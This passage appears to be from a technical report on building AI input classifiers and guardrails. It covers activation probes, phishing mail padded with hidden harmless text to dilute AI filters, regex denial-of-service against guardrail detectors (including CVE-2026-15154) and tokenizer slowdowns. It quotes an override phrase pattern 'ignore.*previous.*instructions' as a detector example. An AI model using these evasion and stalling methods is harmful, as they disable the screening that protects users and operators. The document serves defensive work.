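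In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. In a trial alongside the normal service, the system flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in an earlier publication, but their own table shows a smaller improvement. It lists 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe, so adding the probe slightly raised the refusal rate. The main advantage of adding it was that the system used one-eighth as much compute.

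In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was prompt length. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden among code files in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts in the table below averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

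| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
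| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long text because harmless tokens dilute the signal. If ten consecutive tokens score 8 each and the other 990 score −2, the overall average is −1.9, which looks harmless, but the highest average over ten consecutive tokens is 8. Taking only the highest-scoring tokens also finds the attack, but a long document offers many chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. Averaging over ten tokens removes most of these accidental high scores. Training on long prompts works about as well but cost 22 times as much.

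The probes are in use on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that they do little against attackers who keep adapting. Both projects look for dangerous requests, but the text of a prompt injection is often harmless in itself. "Forward this invoice to the address below" is a normal request when it comes from a user and an attack when it comes from a web page. A probe for prompt injection would have to identify where an instruction came from, and these results don't show how well it could do that.

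Probes also have practical limits. An operator who rents a model through an API normally can't read its activations, and a new model needs a new probe. The guarded model must also start processing the text before the probe can score it, so a probe isn't strictly an input classifier. It can still prevent harm if the application waits for the score before letting the model answer or use a tool.

### Padding with harmless text

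Some phishing e-mails use a technique similar to dilution. In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, of the e-mail security company Sublime Security, described phishing messages that contained long passages of harmless hidden text. One, a fake renewal notice for cloud storage, included the small print of an Adidas newsletter at font size zero. Another, a fake health insurance announcement, contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would give weight to the harmless text and let the message through.

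Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although neither passage contains an instruction and the text is only meant to change a score. In June, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection they see in real mail is an attempt to get a harmless verdict.

There is no evidence so far that the padding succeeds. Sublime's product caught both messages, using signals such as urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. "We did not see it work", Wescott told IT Brew, though he could imagine it working in some circumstances. He had first noticed the method about three months earlier and counted a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. Sublime sells e-mail filters, so it has a reason to report its own successes, and it can't know what other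 filters let through.

Padding a harmful text with harmless words has less effect on a classifier that scores each portion separately and uses the highest score instead of the average. The classifier should also score visible and hidden text separately, so that a hidden passage, such as a harmless romance scene, can't lower the score of the visible message. The presence of several hundred invisible words is worth recording even if the words are harmless.

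### Measuring both errors

An operator needs two numbers for each kind of text: the share of attacks the classifier misses and the share of harmless texts it flags. A single average hides the failures that matter here. The test set should include at least these groups:

| Group | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | known injections | ordinary traffic from the application |
| Altered | the same injections after each class of change | the same ordinary texts after the same changes |
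| Naturally unusual | injections within such documents | mathematics, emoji, scanned pages, source code |
| Multilingual | injections written in each language | texts by native writers in each language |
| Trigger words | injections without the usual words | harmless sentences with them, as in NotInject |

Testing the same texts in altered and unaltered form makes the comparison much clearer, because any change in the verdict must come from the alteration. The operator should run the whole set with and without normalisation at one fixed threshold chosen on other data. Adjusting the threshold for each group would produce better results than the live system could achieve.

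Results need to be reported separately for each language. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on a machine translation of their English set into eight languages and report one AUC for the multilingual set. This shows that the 22M model is weaker outside English, as expected of an encoder without multilingual training. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* accordingly recommends it for English text only. But readers can't tell from a single AUC whether one threshold flags, say, 1% of harmless German text and 10% of harmless Thai text. Translated sentences also lack the mixed scripts and joiners of real writing.

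The groups of harmless texts have to be large. If a classifier flags none of 300 harmless texts, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05%, the level in Anthropic's trial, takes about 6,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

The operator also has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving the error rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect a service where nearly every request is innocent. Missed attacks might need a much higher weight for an agent that can send money, especially if a flag only makes the agent ask the user for confirmation.

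## Why repeated input can stall a pattern matcher

A learned classifier takes about the same time on any two texts with the same number of tokens. A pattern matcher may process one page in a millisecond and take an hour on another of the same length, because some repetitive texts make it try an enormous number of combinations. An attack that exploits this is called regular expression denial of service (ReDoS).

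### Regular expressions

Regular expressions, like the earlier example `fund(s|ing)?`, combine three basic operations: placing parts one after another, choosing between alternatives and repeating a part. The vertical bar separates alternatives, and parentheses group parts together. The other symbols in this section are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `?` | the part before it is optional | `ab?` matches "a" and "ab" |
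| `+` | one or more of the part before it | `ab+` matches "ab", "abb", "abbb" |
| `*` | any number of the part before it, or none | `ab*` matches "a", "ab", "abb" |
| `{2,4}` | between two and four of the part before it | `a{2,4}` matches "aa", "aaa", "aaaa" |
| `.` | any character except a line break | `a.c` matches "abc" and "a-c" |
| `$` | the end of the text | `ab$` matches "ab" only at the end |

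An engine is the program that compares a text with a pattern. It searches a document by trying to fit the pattern starting at the first character, then at the second, and so on until it finds a match or reaches the end.

### A backtracking engine step by step

Most programming languages have used pattern-matching engines that backtrack, trying one way to fit the pattern and, if that fails, going back to try another. *Regular Expression Matching* (Cox, 2009) lists Perl, Python and the widely used library PCRE among the programs that work this way.

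When an engine matches the pattern `a+ab` against the text "aaab", `a+` first matches as many a's as possible, which is all three. The pattern then requires another a, but the next letter is b. The engine goes back one step, leaving `a+` with two a's, and the rest of the pattern then matches the third a and the b.

The pattern `(a+)+$` is much worse. It matches one or more groups, each made of one or more a's, followed by the end of the text. On "aaab", it can't match from the first letter because a b follows the a's, but the engine tries every way of dividing the a's into groups before it rejects that starting point.

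| Attempt | Groups | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaa | b |
| 2 | aa, a | b |
| 3 | aa | a |
| 4 | a, aa | b |
| 5 | a, a, a | b |
| 6 | a, a | a |
| 7 | a | a |

Every attempt fails because the pattern requires the text to end where the engine finds another letter. Attempts 1, 2, 4 and 5 use all three a's. In general, a run of n letters has n − 1 places between letters, and at each place the engine can start a new group or continue the old one, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide the full run. For 30 letters that is 536,870,912 ways, and the earlier example machine, at a hundred million steps a second, would take more than five seconds to try them all. The attempts that use only part of the run almost double the count, and starting again from the second letter, the third and so on almost doubles it again.

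If the text ended after the last `a`, the engine would succeed on its first attempt. The engine is slow on texts that almost match this pattern. The inner repetition is unnecessary, since `a+$` finds a match in the same texts.

A text that does match can be slow too. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, tested a pattern of n optional a's followed by n compulsory ones against a text of exactly n a's. The pattern matches only if every optional a is skipped. A backtracking engine tries using each optional a before skipping it, so it finds the match last, after about 2^n combinations. Perl took more than a minute on a short string.

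### Phrases with gaps

In lists of suspicious phrases, gaps are much more common than nested repetitions like `(a+)+`, which are rare. An operator might write `ignore.*previous.*instructions`, where each `.*` allows any text, to catch an instruction even when someone has put extra words into it. Such patterns take polynomial time, which grows with a fixed power of the input's length. This growth is slower than exponential, but the total time can still be very large because a classifier accepts long documents.

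Replace the three words with single letters to get `x.*y.*z`, and suppose the text consists of n copies of x, then n copies of y, with no z. The number of steps follows from three choices:

1. The engine can start at any of the n copies of x.
2. From each x, the first gap can end before any of the n copies of y.
3. From each y, the engine looks for a z at every remaining position. There are n such positions after the first y, counting the end of the text, and one after the last, so the average is about n/2.

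Multiplying these gives about n³/2 checks for z. The exact number is n²(n + 1)/2.

| n | Backtracking | Time at 100 million steps a second | One pass over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 550 | under a thousandth of a second | 20 |
| 100 | 505,000 | 5 thousandths of a second | 200 |
| 1,000 | 500,500,000 | 5 seconds | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,050,000,000 | 83 minutes | 20,000 |

Real words slow the engine further because it moves through the gaps one character at a time. A text with 1,000 copies of "ignore" and 1,000 of "previous", each followed by a space, has 16,000 characters. The engine has a million pairs to try and searches an average of 4,500 characters after each one, which takes 4.5 billion steps, or 45 seconds. Some engines avoid this case by first checking whether a required word such as "instructions" occurs, but an operator can't rely on this check for every pattern.

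The dot normally stops at a line break, so in an ordinary document each gap has to fit on one line. The spaced view from the cleaning stage puts the whole document on a single line, which removes this accidental protection.

None of this work is necessary. If the text contains x, y and z in that order, then the first x will do, since any later x leaves less text to search. The same applies to the first y after it. A matcher therefore only has to remember how far through the phrase it has got:

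```
next = 0
for item in text:
    if item == phrase[next]:
        next = next + 1
        if next == length(phrase):
            return MATCH
return NO_MATCH
```

For n = 1,000 this takes one pass over 2,000 items, compared with half a billion steps.

Unlimited gaps also cause false alarms, since a long article may use all three words in unrelated paragraphs. A limit on the gap, such as `x.{0,40}y.{0,40}z`, is more accurate and keeps a backtracking engine under 2,000 checks per starting point. The single-pass matcher can enforce the same limit. For each part of the phrase, it records the latest position where the phrase had matched up to that part, and it extends the match only if the next part falls within the limit.

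### Fixed patterns and unlucky text

An outage at Stack Exchange, the company behind the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, shows how harmless a slow pattern can look. In July 2016 the company used the expression `^[\s\u200c]+|[\s\u200c]+$` to remove white space from the beginning and end of a line. Here `^` stands for the beginning, `\s` for any white space, and `\u200c` for the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character used in Persian. According to the company's account, as quoted in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), somebody had posted a line of code with about 20,000 consecutive white-space characters.

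The company noted that the simpler pattern `\s+$` has the same problem. The engine starts at the first space, runs through all 20,000 and finds that the text doesn't end there. It backtracks one space at a time without finding a match, then starts again at the second space, where 19,999 remain. Repeating this from every space takes 20,000 × 20,001 / 2, or about 200 million, steps. That takes only two seconds on the machine assumed above, but the post was on the home page, so every visit to that page repeated the work.

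The load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, also used the home page to check each server's health. *This Regular Expression Has Been Replaced With a Substring Function* (2016) quotes the company's explanation that the load balancer took the slow servers out of service, which made the entire site unavailable. According to *When Regex Goes Wrong*, the outage lasted 34 minutes, with ten spent finding the cause, 14 writing a fix and ten installing it.

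An input classifier trims white space while cleaning the text, before it looks for suspicious phrases, so a slow trimming pattern can stall the program before screening begins. A loop that steps back from the last character until it reaches something other than a space trims trailing white space in linear time. Giskard, a library for testing AI systems, had a comparable flaw in a step that removes punctuation. According to GitHub's *ReDoS in Giskard text perturbation detector*, the step's pattern for recognising web addresses could take exponential time on certain texts until version 2.15.5 corrected it.

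Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, had a larger outage in July 2019 after it introduced a new regular expression. *Backtrack Collapse* identifies the damaging part as `.*.*=.*`. The two adjacent `.*` wildcards can divide the same text between them in many ways, so the work grows with the square of the text's length even from a single starting point. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, and the service was down for 27 minutes, according to the company's statements in *Cloudflare Outage Caused by Regular Expression* (2019).

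### CVE-2026-15154

In those cases the operator wrote the pattern and other people supplied only the text, but a flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift AI let whoever sent a request supply both. OpenShift AI includes a set of input classifiers called guardrails-detectors. A separate program, the Guardrails Orchestrator, applies detectors to a language model's input and output. Red Hat's *Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service* lists regular-expression detectors as the built-in kind.

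Each request to these detectors contained the text and a list of patterns to apply. An entry could be the name of a built-in pattern. Red Hat's bug report, *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), explains that the program treated any other entry as a custom pattern and passed it unchanged to Python's standard regular expression engine. That engine backtracks and has no time limit. The program did not limit the length or complexity of the pattern, or the length of the text.

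The report's example matches the pattern `(a+)+$` against a few dozen a's followed by an exclamation mark. One such request would occupy a worker, a process that handles requests, practically indefinitely. The standard installation starts four workers, so four simultaneous requests would stop the detector. Nobody could then use the language model if the orchestrator failed closed, while everyone could use it without screening if the orchestrator failed open.

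Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), the public record, gives it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. An attacker would need access to a neighbouring network, but no account or help from a user. Rob Geada, who maintains the project, confirmed that end users don't normally call the detectors directly, because their requests go through the orchestrator or another program. This is a fair reason for a lower score. But the score is based only on the flaw's effect on availability, which is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's acknowledgement in its own *CVE-2026-15154* that an attacker might be able to bypass the guardrails.

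Red Hat found the flaw in an internal audit of OpenShift AI. The audit is listed in the bug report as "Project Glasswing (Mythos)", and Mythos is an Anthropic model. The auditors reported the flaw on 26 June 2026, and Red Hat published it on 8 July. The faulty code had never been in a numbered release of the open-source project, but the product uses the project's latest development code directly, so versions 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 of OpenShift AI all needed fixes. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:53263*, the 11 August advisory for version 3.3.6, is labelled "critical", but it covers 18 flaws and the label doesn't change this one's rating. An assessment in the public record on the day of publication lists no known exploitation.

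Giskard had a similar flaw. GitHub's *Giskard has a Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in RegexMatching Check* (2026) reports that one of its checks passed a user's pattern to Python's regular expression engine without a time limit. The risk was smaller because developers run the library on their own machines and normally write the patterns themselves.

Hostile patterns and hostile text need different defences.

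| | Hostile text, fixed pattern | Hostile pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the pattern | the operator | the attacker |
| Example | white space at Stack Exchange | guardrails-detectors |
| Can the operator check the pattern in advance? | yes | no |
| Main defence | rewrite slow patterns or change the engine | accept only the names of approved patterns |

If an application must accept patterns from strangers, it needs an engine with guaranteed limits on both time and memory. Capping the length of the text is not enough, because a hostile pattern can stall a backtracking engine on a text of fewer than 50 characters.

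### How often attackers use slow patterns

The evidence on real attacks is contradictory. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 research papers in *SoK* and write that they know of no public description of a denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS. They treat the outages at Stack Exchange and Cloudflare as reliability failures because no attacker was involved.

Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They collected 490 published ReDoS flaws and compared those from 2019 to 2023 with their own list of exploited vulnerabilities, which draws on a US government catalogue and data from three industrial partners. The list included 277 of the 286 flaws from those years (97%). But the government catalogue, which they call the most reliable source, contains none of the 490,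 so the 97% figure comes entirely from the partners' data. The paper also describes no attacks. The figure seems too high to accept without knowing what the partners counted as exploitation.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also criticise much of the research for assuming that attackers can send very long texts. In some studies, it took 100,000 to a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, while common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. This criticism applies less to input classifiers, which routinely process long documents from strangers.

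### Checking patterns in advance

An operator with a fixed list of patterns can run it through a tool that looks for slow ones. Some tools analyse the pattern itself, others generate texts and measure how long the engine takes, and some do both. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five of them on more than 3,000 patterns from a public library and from real programs. Together, the tools flagged 1,411 patterns, of which 1,051 were flagged by only one tool and five were flagged by all five.

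Of the 2,853 patterns in the public library, a tool called Saferegex flagged 608 and another, RAT, flagged 74. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of Saferegex's warnings are false. RAT's designer tried to avoid false alarms, but RAT also flagged some patterns that every other tool passed. Either RAT still raises false alarms or the other tools miss real problems. A third tool, ReDoSHunter, reported polynomial problems in this library about five times as often as exponential ones. The most common problem was two neighbouring repetitions that accept some of the same characters, like the two gaps in Cloudflare's pattern.

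To balance these errors, Mahassadi and colleagues combined the tools' results and counted a pattern as vulnerable only if certain pairs of tools agreed. This rule classed 440 of the library's patterns, or 15%, as vulnerable. (The paper describes the 15% as the share that at least one tool flagged, but Saferegex alone flagged more than that.) Developers often copy patterns from such libraries, so an operator should test borrowed patterns too.

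RegexScalpel, an automatic repair tool, proposed corrections for 401 of the 537 patterns that the combined rule identified across all the collections, and 364 of the corrections passed a second check. Many of the corrections limit a repetition to 500 or tie the pattern to the beginning and end of the text, which can change what the pattern matches. For example, a phrase detector tied to both ends of the text would miss the phrase when it appears within a longer document.

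Since the tools disagree, an operator should also time each pattern on repetitive texts of increasing length. If doubling the length multiplies the time by four or eight, the growth is quadratic or cubic, respectively. This test can still miss the text that slows the pattern most, so changing the engine is a better solution.

### Following every possibility at once

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a method that avoids backtracking. It represents the pattern as a set of states, each recording how much of the pattern a possible match has completed. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of every state possible at the current character.

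For `x.*y.*z`, the engine is looking for an x in state 0, has found one in state 1, and has found a later y in state 2. In state 3, the match is complete. State 0 always stays on the list because a match could begin anywhere.

| Character read | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|
| x | 0, 1 |
| x | 0, 1 |
| y | 0, 1, 2 |
| y | 0, 1, 2 |
| end of text | no state 3, so no match |

The second x adds no new entry to the list, because a match that began at the first x and one that began at the second are both in state 1, and whatever comes next will affect them in the same way. A backtracking engine would explore the rest of the text separately for each. If the pattern has m states and the text has n characters, Thompson's method takes at most about m × n steps, or 8,000 for four states and 2,000 characters.

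A backtracking engine can also limit its time to about m × n, for a pattern with m states and a text of n characters, by recording every combination of state and position that has failed so that it never tries the same one twice. This takes extra memory because the record may need m × n entries, which could be ten million for a pattern with 100 states and a text of 100,000 characters.

The best-known engine built on Thompson's approach is Google's RE2. It grew out of a public search service for source code, where strangers could submit regular expressions. Cox (2010) announced its open-source release in *Regular Expression Article #3*. Guardrail products have begun to use such engines. For example, Bifrost's documentation, *Custom Regex*, specifies the Go language's standard engine, which is compatible with RE2.

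Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the defences in the main engines of nine languages:

| Language | Defence | On by default | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | none | no | not safe |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | additional linear-time engine | no | partly safe |
| C# | time limit, additional linear-time engine | no | partly safe |
| Ruby | record of failed attempts, time limit | yes | partly safe |
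| Java | limited record of earlier results | yes | partly safe |
| PHP | limit on steps | yes | partly safe |
| Perl | limit on steps, record of earlier results | yes | partly safe |
| Rust, Go | linear-time engine only | yes | safe |

They also generated texts to make a sample of 1,000 suspect patterns run slowly, and compared old and new versions of the engines with any optional defences switched on. The improvements were large but incomplete. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. These measurements are better evidence than the blog post that Mahassadi and colleagues cite for their claim that Ruby 3.2 makes ReDoS impossible.

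Python matters most here because so many language-model applications use it. Its standard regular-expression engine still had no time limit in July 2026, according to Red Hat's bug report. A Python program can call RE2 through a separate package, which is probably the easiest improvement for most phrase lists.

### Features that linear-time engines give up

Linear-time engines usually don't support backreferences or lookaround. A backreference matches the same text that an earlier part of the pattern matched, so `(.+) \1` finds a doubled word or phrase. Lookaround checks what comes before or after a position without including it in the match, so `ignore(?! this warning)` finds "ignore" except when "this warning" follows it.

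Thompson's method can't handle backreferences because it merges possible matches that have reached the same state. Those matches may have captured different words, and the engine would have to keep them separate to determine which word to look for next. The problem is serious enough that researchers have written papers about it, including *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026).

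A phrase detector rarely needs either feature. The exception for "ignore this warning" can be a second pattern whose matches the program subtracts from those of the first. Some engines fall back to backtracking when a pattern contains an unsupported feature, as Node.js does even with its linear-time engine switched on. A single backreference can therefore silently remove the protection from that pattern. An engine that rejects the pattern with an error is safer.

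### Many fixed phrases at once

Matching a list of fixed phrases doesn't require a regular-expression engine. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an algorithm in 1975 that finds any number of phrases in one pass over the text. It arranges the phrases in a tree with one state for each distinct beginning, so that "system prompt" and "system message" share the states for "system " and then branch. It also gives each state a link to follow when the next character doesn't fit. The link leads to the state for the longest proper suffix of the matched text that is also the beginning of a phrase.

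Suppose the list contains "system prompt" and "prompt injection", and the text is "system prompt injection". The program reports "system prompt" after 13 characters. The next character is a space, which can't continue that phrase, so the program follows the link from there to the state for "prompt", which a space can continue. It reports "prompt injection" nine letters later, without having reread any characters.

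Each link the program follows shortens the partial match it is tracking, and each character it reads lengthens that match by at most one, so it can't follow more links than it has read characters. The total running time is proportional to the combined length of the phrases, plus the length of the text, plus the number of matches. For 5,000 phrases and a text of 100,000 characters, searching for each phrase separately would take at least half a billion steps, while Aho–Corasick takes at most about 200,000 after building the tree.

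If the 5,000 phrases are each 20 bytes long and few share a beginning, the tree has about 100,000 states. Storing a four-byte entry in every state for each of the 256 possible next bytes would take about 100 megabytes of memory. Most implementations save space by storing only the entries that lead to another state.

The algorithm finds only exact phrases, but this is less of a restriction after the cleaning stage, which removes differences in capitals, spacing and stylistic letters. To match phrases with gaps, the operator can put the individual words in the tree and pass each word the algorithm finds to the single-pass matcher described earlier. Together, the algorithm and the matcher can handle the typical phrase list in linear time without regular expressions.

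| Method | Time on a text of length n | Extra memory | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | up to exponential in n | small | none |
| Backtracking with a record of failures | m × n | up to m × n | usually no backreferences or lookaround |
| Thompson's method | m × n | m | no backreferences or lookaround |
| Aho–Corasick | n plus number of matches | total length of phrases | fixed phrases only |

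### Limits of linear-time matching

"Linear" refers to the length of the text, but matching time also depends on the size of the pattern. A state-based engine usually expands a counted repetition into copies, so the short pattern `x{1000}y` needs about 1,000 states. On a text of 100,000 x's, nearly all of these states remain possible at each character, so the engine performs about a hundred million steps. Fifty such patterns would take the example machine 50 seconds. Nested counts multiply, so a thousand repetitions of a thousand repetitions would need a million states. RE2 rejects counts above 1,000 for this reason. Bhuiyan and colleagues credit Turoňová and co-workers with observing that counted repetitions can make such engines take a long time to prepare a pattern or use too much memory. Turoňová's group also developed an alternative that uses counters instead of copies.

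Memory becomes a greater problem when an engine is designed to be faster than Thompson's method. RE2 numbers each combination of possible states and stores which combination follows from each character. It can then process most characters with one lookup instead of m steps. But m states can form up to 2^m combinations. The pattern `x.{40}y` requires exactly 40 characters between x and y, so the engine has to track which of the last 41 characters were x's, which gives 2^41 possibilities, or about 2.2 trillion.

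A text of 100,000 characters can produce only about 100,000 of these combinations, because each character adds at most one. RE2 creates them only as they occur and limits the memory they may use. If it has to discard them too often, it returns to the slower method, which needs about 4 million steps for this pattern and text. The time still grows linearly with the length of the text, but RE2 may be many times slower on a hostile document than on the ordinary ones an operator used to measure its speed. Limited gaps such as `.{0,40}` can have the same effect, so a change that helps a backtracking engine can slow down RE2. The single-pass matcher doesn't have this problem because it stores only one position for each part of the phrase.

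The guarantee of linear time also applies to only one search, and a program that wants every match performs many. For example, the pattern `x.*z|x` prefers a long match ending in z but accepts a single x. In a text of n x's with no z, the engine has to read to the end before it can rule out a z and match the first x. It then does the same from the second x, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 steps. For 100,000 characters, that is about five billion steps, which would take the example machine 50 seconds.

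Red Hat's detector searched for every match, as programs often do to highlight or remove suspicious passages. A classifier that needs only a yes-or-no result can stop at the first match of each pattern. One that has to report positions can stop after a fixed number of matches and record that there may be more.

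## What tokenizers, normalisers and approximate matching cost

A linear-time pattern matcher limits the running time of only one stage of a classifier. The tokenizer and the normaliser can still take far longer on some texts than on others of the same length, and a matcher that tolerates spelling mistakes takes a lot of computation on any long text.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind the byte-level tokenizers described earlier. Its vocabulary is a ranked list of tokens, each either a single byte or a combination of two other tokens. A program splits the text into single bytes, then repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair whose combination ranks highest, until no neighbouring pair forms a token.

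GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* gives the example of the string "abacbb" and a vocabulary of seven tokens, ordered a, b, c, ac, bb, ab, acbb.

| Pieces | Best-ranked pair |
|---|---|
| a, b, a, c, b, b | a + c |
| a, b, ac, b, b | b + b |
| a, b, ac, bb | a + b |
| ab, ac, bb | ac + bb |
| ab, acbb | none |

The first two letters could have formed "ab" immediately, but "ac" and "bb" rank higher and come first. Text added at the end can also change the tokens before it. The string "abacb" has three tokens (ab, ac, b), but adding another "b" to make "abacbb" reduces the count to two. A program therefore can't get a document's exact token count by adding up the counts of its chunks.

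### Why rescanning takes quadratic time

The simplest program checks every neighbouring pair again after each merge. A run of n characters starts with n − 1 pairs, and each merge removes one. If merging continued until a single token remained, the program would make (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 checks, which is n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2. In practice merging stops earlier because tokens have a maximum length, but this saves little. Even if no token could be longer than two characters, a program that joined all the characters in pairs would make three-quarters of those checks.

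For 100,000 characters, n²/2 is five billion checks, or 50 seconds on the earlier example machine.

A priority queue, a data structure usually built as a heap, avoids the rescanning by keeping the best-ranked pair ready. Adding or removing an entry takes about log₂ n steps. Each merge changes only the pairs next to it, so the program updates only a few entries. The total is roughly n log₂ n steps, or about 1.7 million for 100,000 characters, which takes about a fiftieth of a second.

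OpenAI's original GPT-2 tokenizer used rescanning. *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?* starts from a Rust port of that program, which takes 24 rounds of merging to turn one example sentence into eight tokens. The GPT-2 program joins every copy of the best pair in the same round. This greatly reduces the work on a run of one repeated character, but helps less if the characters vary.

### How splitting hides the problem

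Most users never notice quadratic merging because tokenizers usually split the text first. A regular expression cuts it into words, numbers, punctuation and spaces, and the program merges bytes only within each piece. The next table shows the number of checks for three texts of 100,000 characters.

| Text | Pieces | Checks with rescanning |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 5 characters, as in ordinary prose | 20,000 | 200,000 |
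| Pieces of 100 characters | 1,000 | 4,950,000 |
| One unbroken run | 1 | 4,999,950,000 |

Common words take even less work. OpenAI's library tiktoken looks up each piece in the vocabulary first and runs the merging procedure only if the whole piece is not a token (source code in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*).

A long unbroken run can be harmless, such as a row of dashes between two parts of a plain-text document. A classifier can also create one during its cleaning stage, because the joined view has no spaces or punctuation. An ordinary article becomes a long run of letters, interrupted only by occasional numbers. The joined view should go to the pattern matcher and never to a tokenizer.

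The splitting step also carries risks because it uses a regular expression. tiktoken could crash on long repetitive texts because its patterns backtracked excessively, until the project accepted a fix in October 2024. *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking* (l0rinc, 2024) changed the patterns so that most repetitions never give back characters they have matched. l0rinc tested the new patterns on strings of a million repeated characters. The change also made ordinary tokenisation about 20% faster. During the review, l0rinc noted that a very long run of spaces followed by a letter would still cause a failure.

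The project had also tried a limit on backtracking but removed it because it caused problems with some of OpenAI's internal tokenizers. In version 0.12.0, the main encoding function returns an error if the pattern engine stops before finishing. The learned classifier then has no tokens to score, and the program has to treat the result as missing, not as safe.

### The tiktoken and Harmony cases

In April 2024, after several users had reported slow inputs, mikolalysenko (2024) proposed replacing the quadratic merging in js-tiktoken, a JavaScript version of tiktoken, with a priority queue. According to the proposal, an attacker could use such inputs to deny service to applications that check user input with js-tiktoken, which would include any input classifier that uses it.

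That November, Willison (2024) passed on a similar warning from Tom MacWright about the Python library tiktoken in *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*. A single string of 100,000 characters might stall an application that passed it directly to tiktoken. A report of the problem had been open for more than a year. Willison recommended truncating text to a set number of characters before counting its tokens.

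The same kind of delay appeared in 2026 with Harmony, the message format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. According to ztimothy96 (2026), a request with a very long repetitive sequence could take the Harmony tokenizer minutes to process. The tokenizer ran inside the server's event loop, which switches between requests, so every other user had to wait.

The proposed fix moves tokenisation to a separate thread. This lets the server answer other requests, but the slow request still needs as much computation. Enough such requests would occupy all available threads, so the server also needs a faster tokenizer or a limit on the input.

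tiktoken itself seems to have improved. A proposed optimisation from May 2026, by augustasio (2026), in *Add 2-byte pair lookup table to skip hashmap for initial BPE merge*, describes two merging procedures in the library. Pieces shorter than 100 bytes use rescanning, which needs fewer than 5,000 checks at that length, and longer pieces use a heap. Jain (2026) released *tiktoken 0.14.0* on 17 August, so that version probably includes the heap too.

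However, Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, still describe tiktoken as quadratic on certain inputs. They may have tested an older version, since conference papers usually go through months of review. An operator can check an installed version with the doubling test used for patterns, using unbroken runs of 50,000 and 100,000 characters. Ports to other languages need a separate test because they may contain older code.

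### Tokenising from left to right

Both rescanning and the usual heap method need a complete piece of text before they start, and they have to begin again if the text grows. GitHub needed running token counts while assembling prompts for its programming assistant Copilot, and it also processes billions of source files from strangers. It therefore wrote a tokenizer that works from left to right in linear time.

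GitHub's method stores only the last token of the correct result for each beginning of the text. For "abacbb", the last tokens after one to five characters are a, ab, a, ac and b. To find the last token of the whole string, the program considers every token that matches its end:

| Candidate | Last token before it | Correct tokens for the two together | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | bb | no |
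| bb | ac | acbb | no |
| acbb | ab | ab, acbb | yes |

A candidate is valid if tokenising it together with the token before it gives the same two tokens. The program finds the candidates with the Aho–Corasick algorithm from the previous section. The number of candidates depends on the vocabulary, not on the length of the text, so the total time is linear.

In GitHub's own benchmark, this tokenizer was almost four times as fast as tiktoken on random text with the usual splitting, and about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's library, but the package's documentation on docs.rs describes its typical speed as similar to tiktoken's. The worst case matters more for a classifier, and both sources report that GitHub's method remains linear there, while the version of tiktoken GitHub tested was quadratic.

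Jiang and Gong developed another left-to-right algorithm that provably takes O(log² t) time per byte, meaning at most a constant times log² t, where t is the length of the longest token. A text of n bytes therefore takes O(n log² t) time. If the longest token has 128 bytes, log₂ t is 7 and its square is 49. A longer text doesn't change that figure, because t depends only on the vocabulary.

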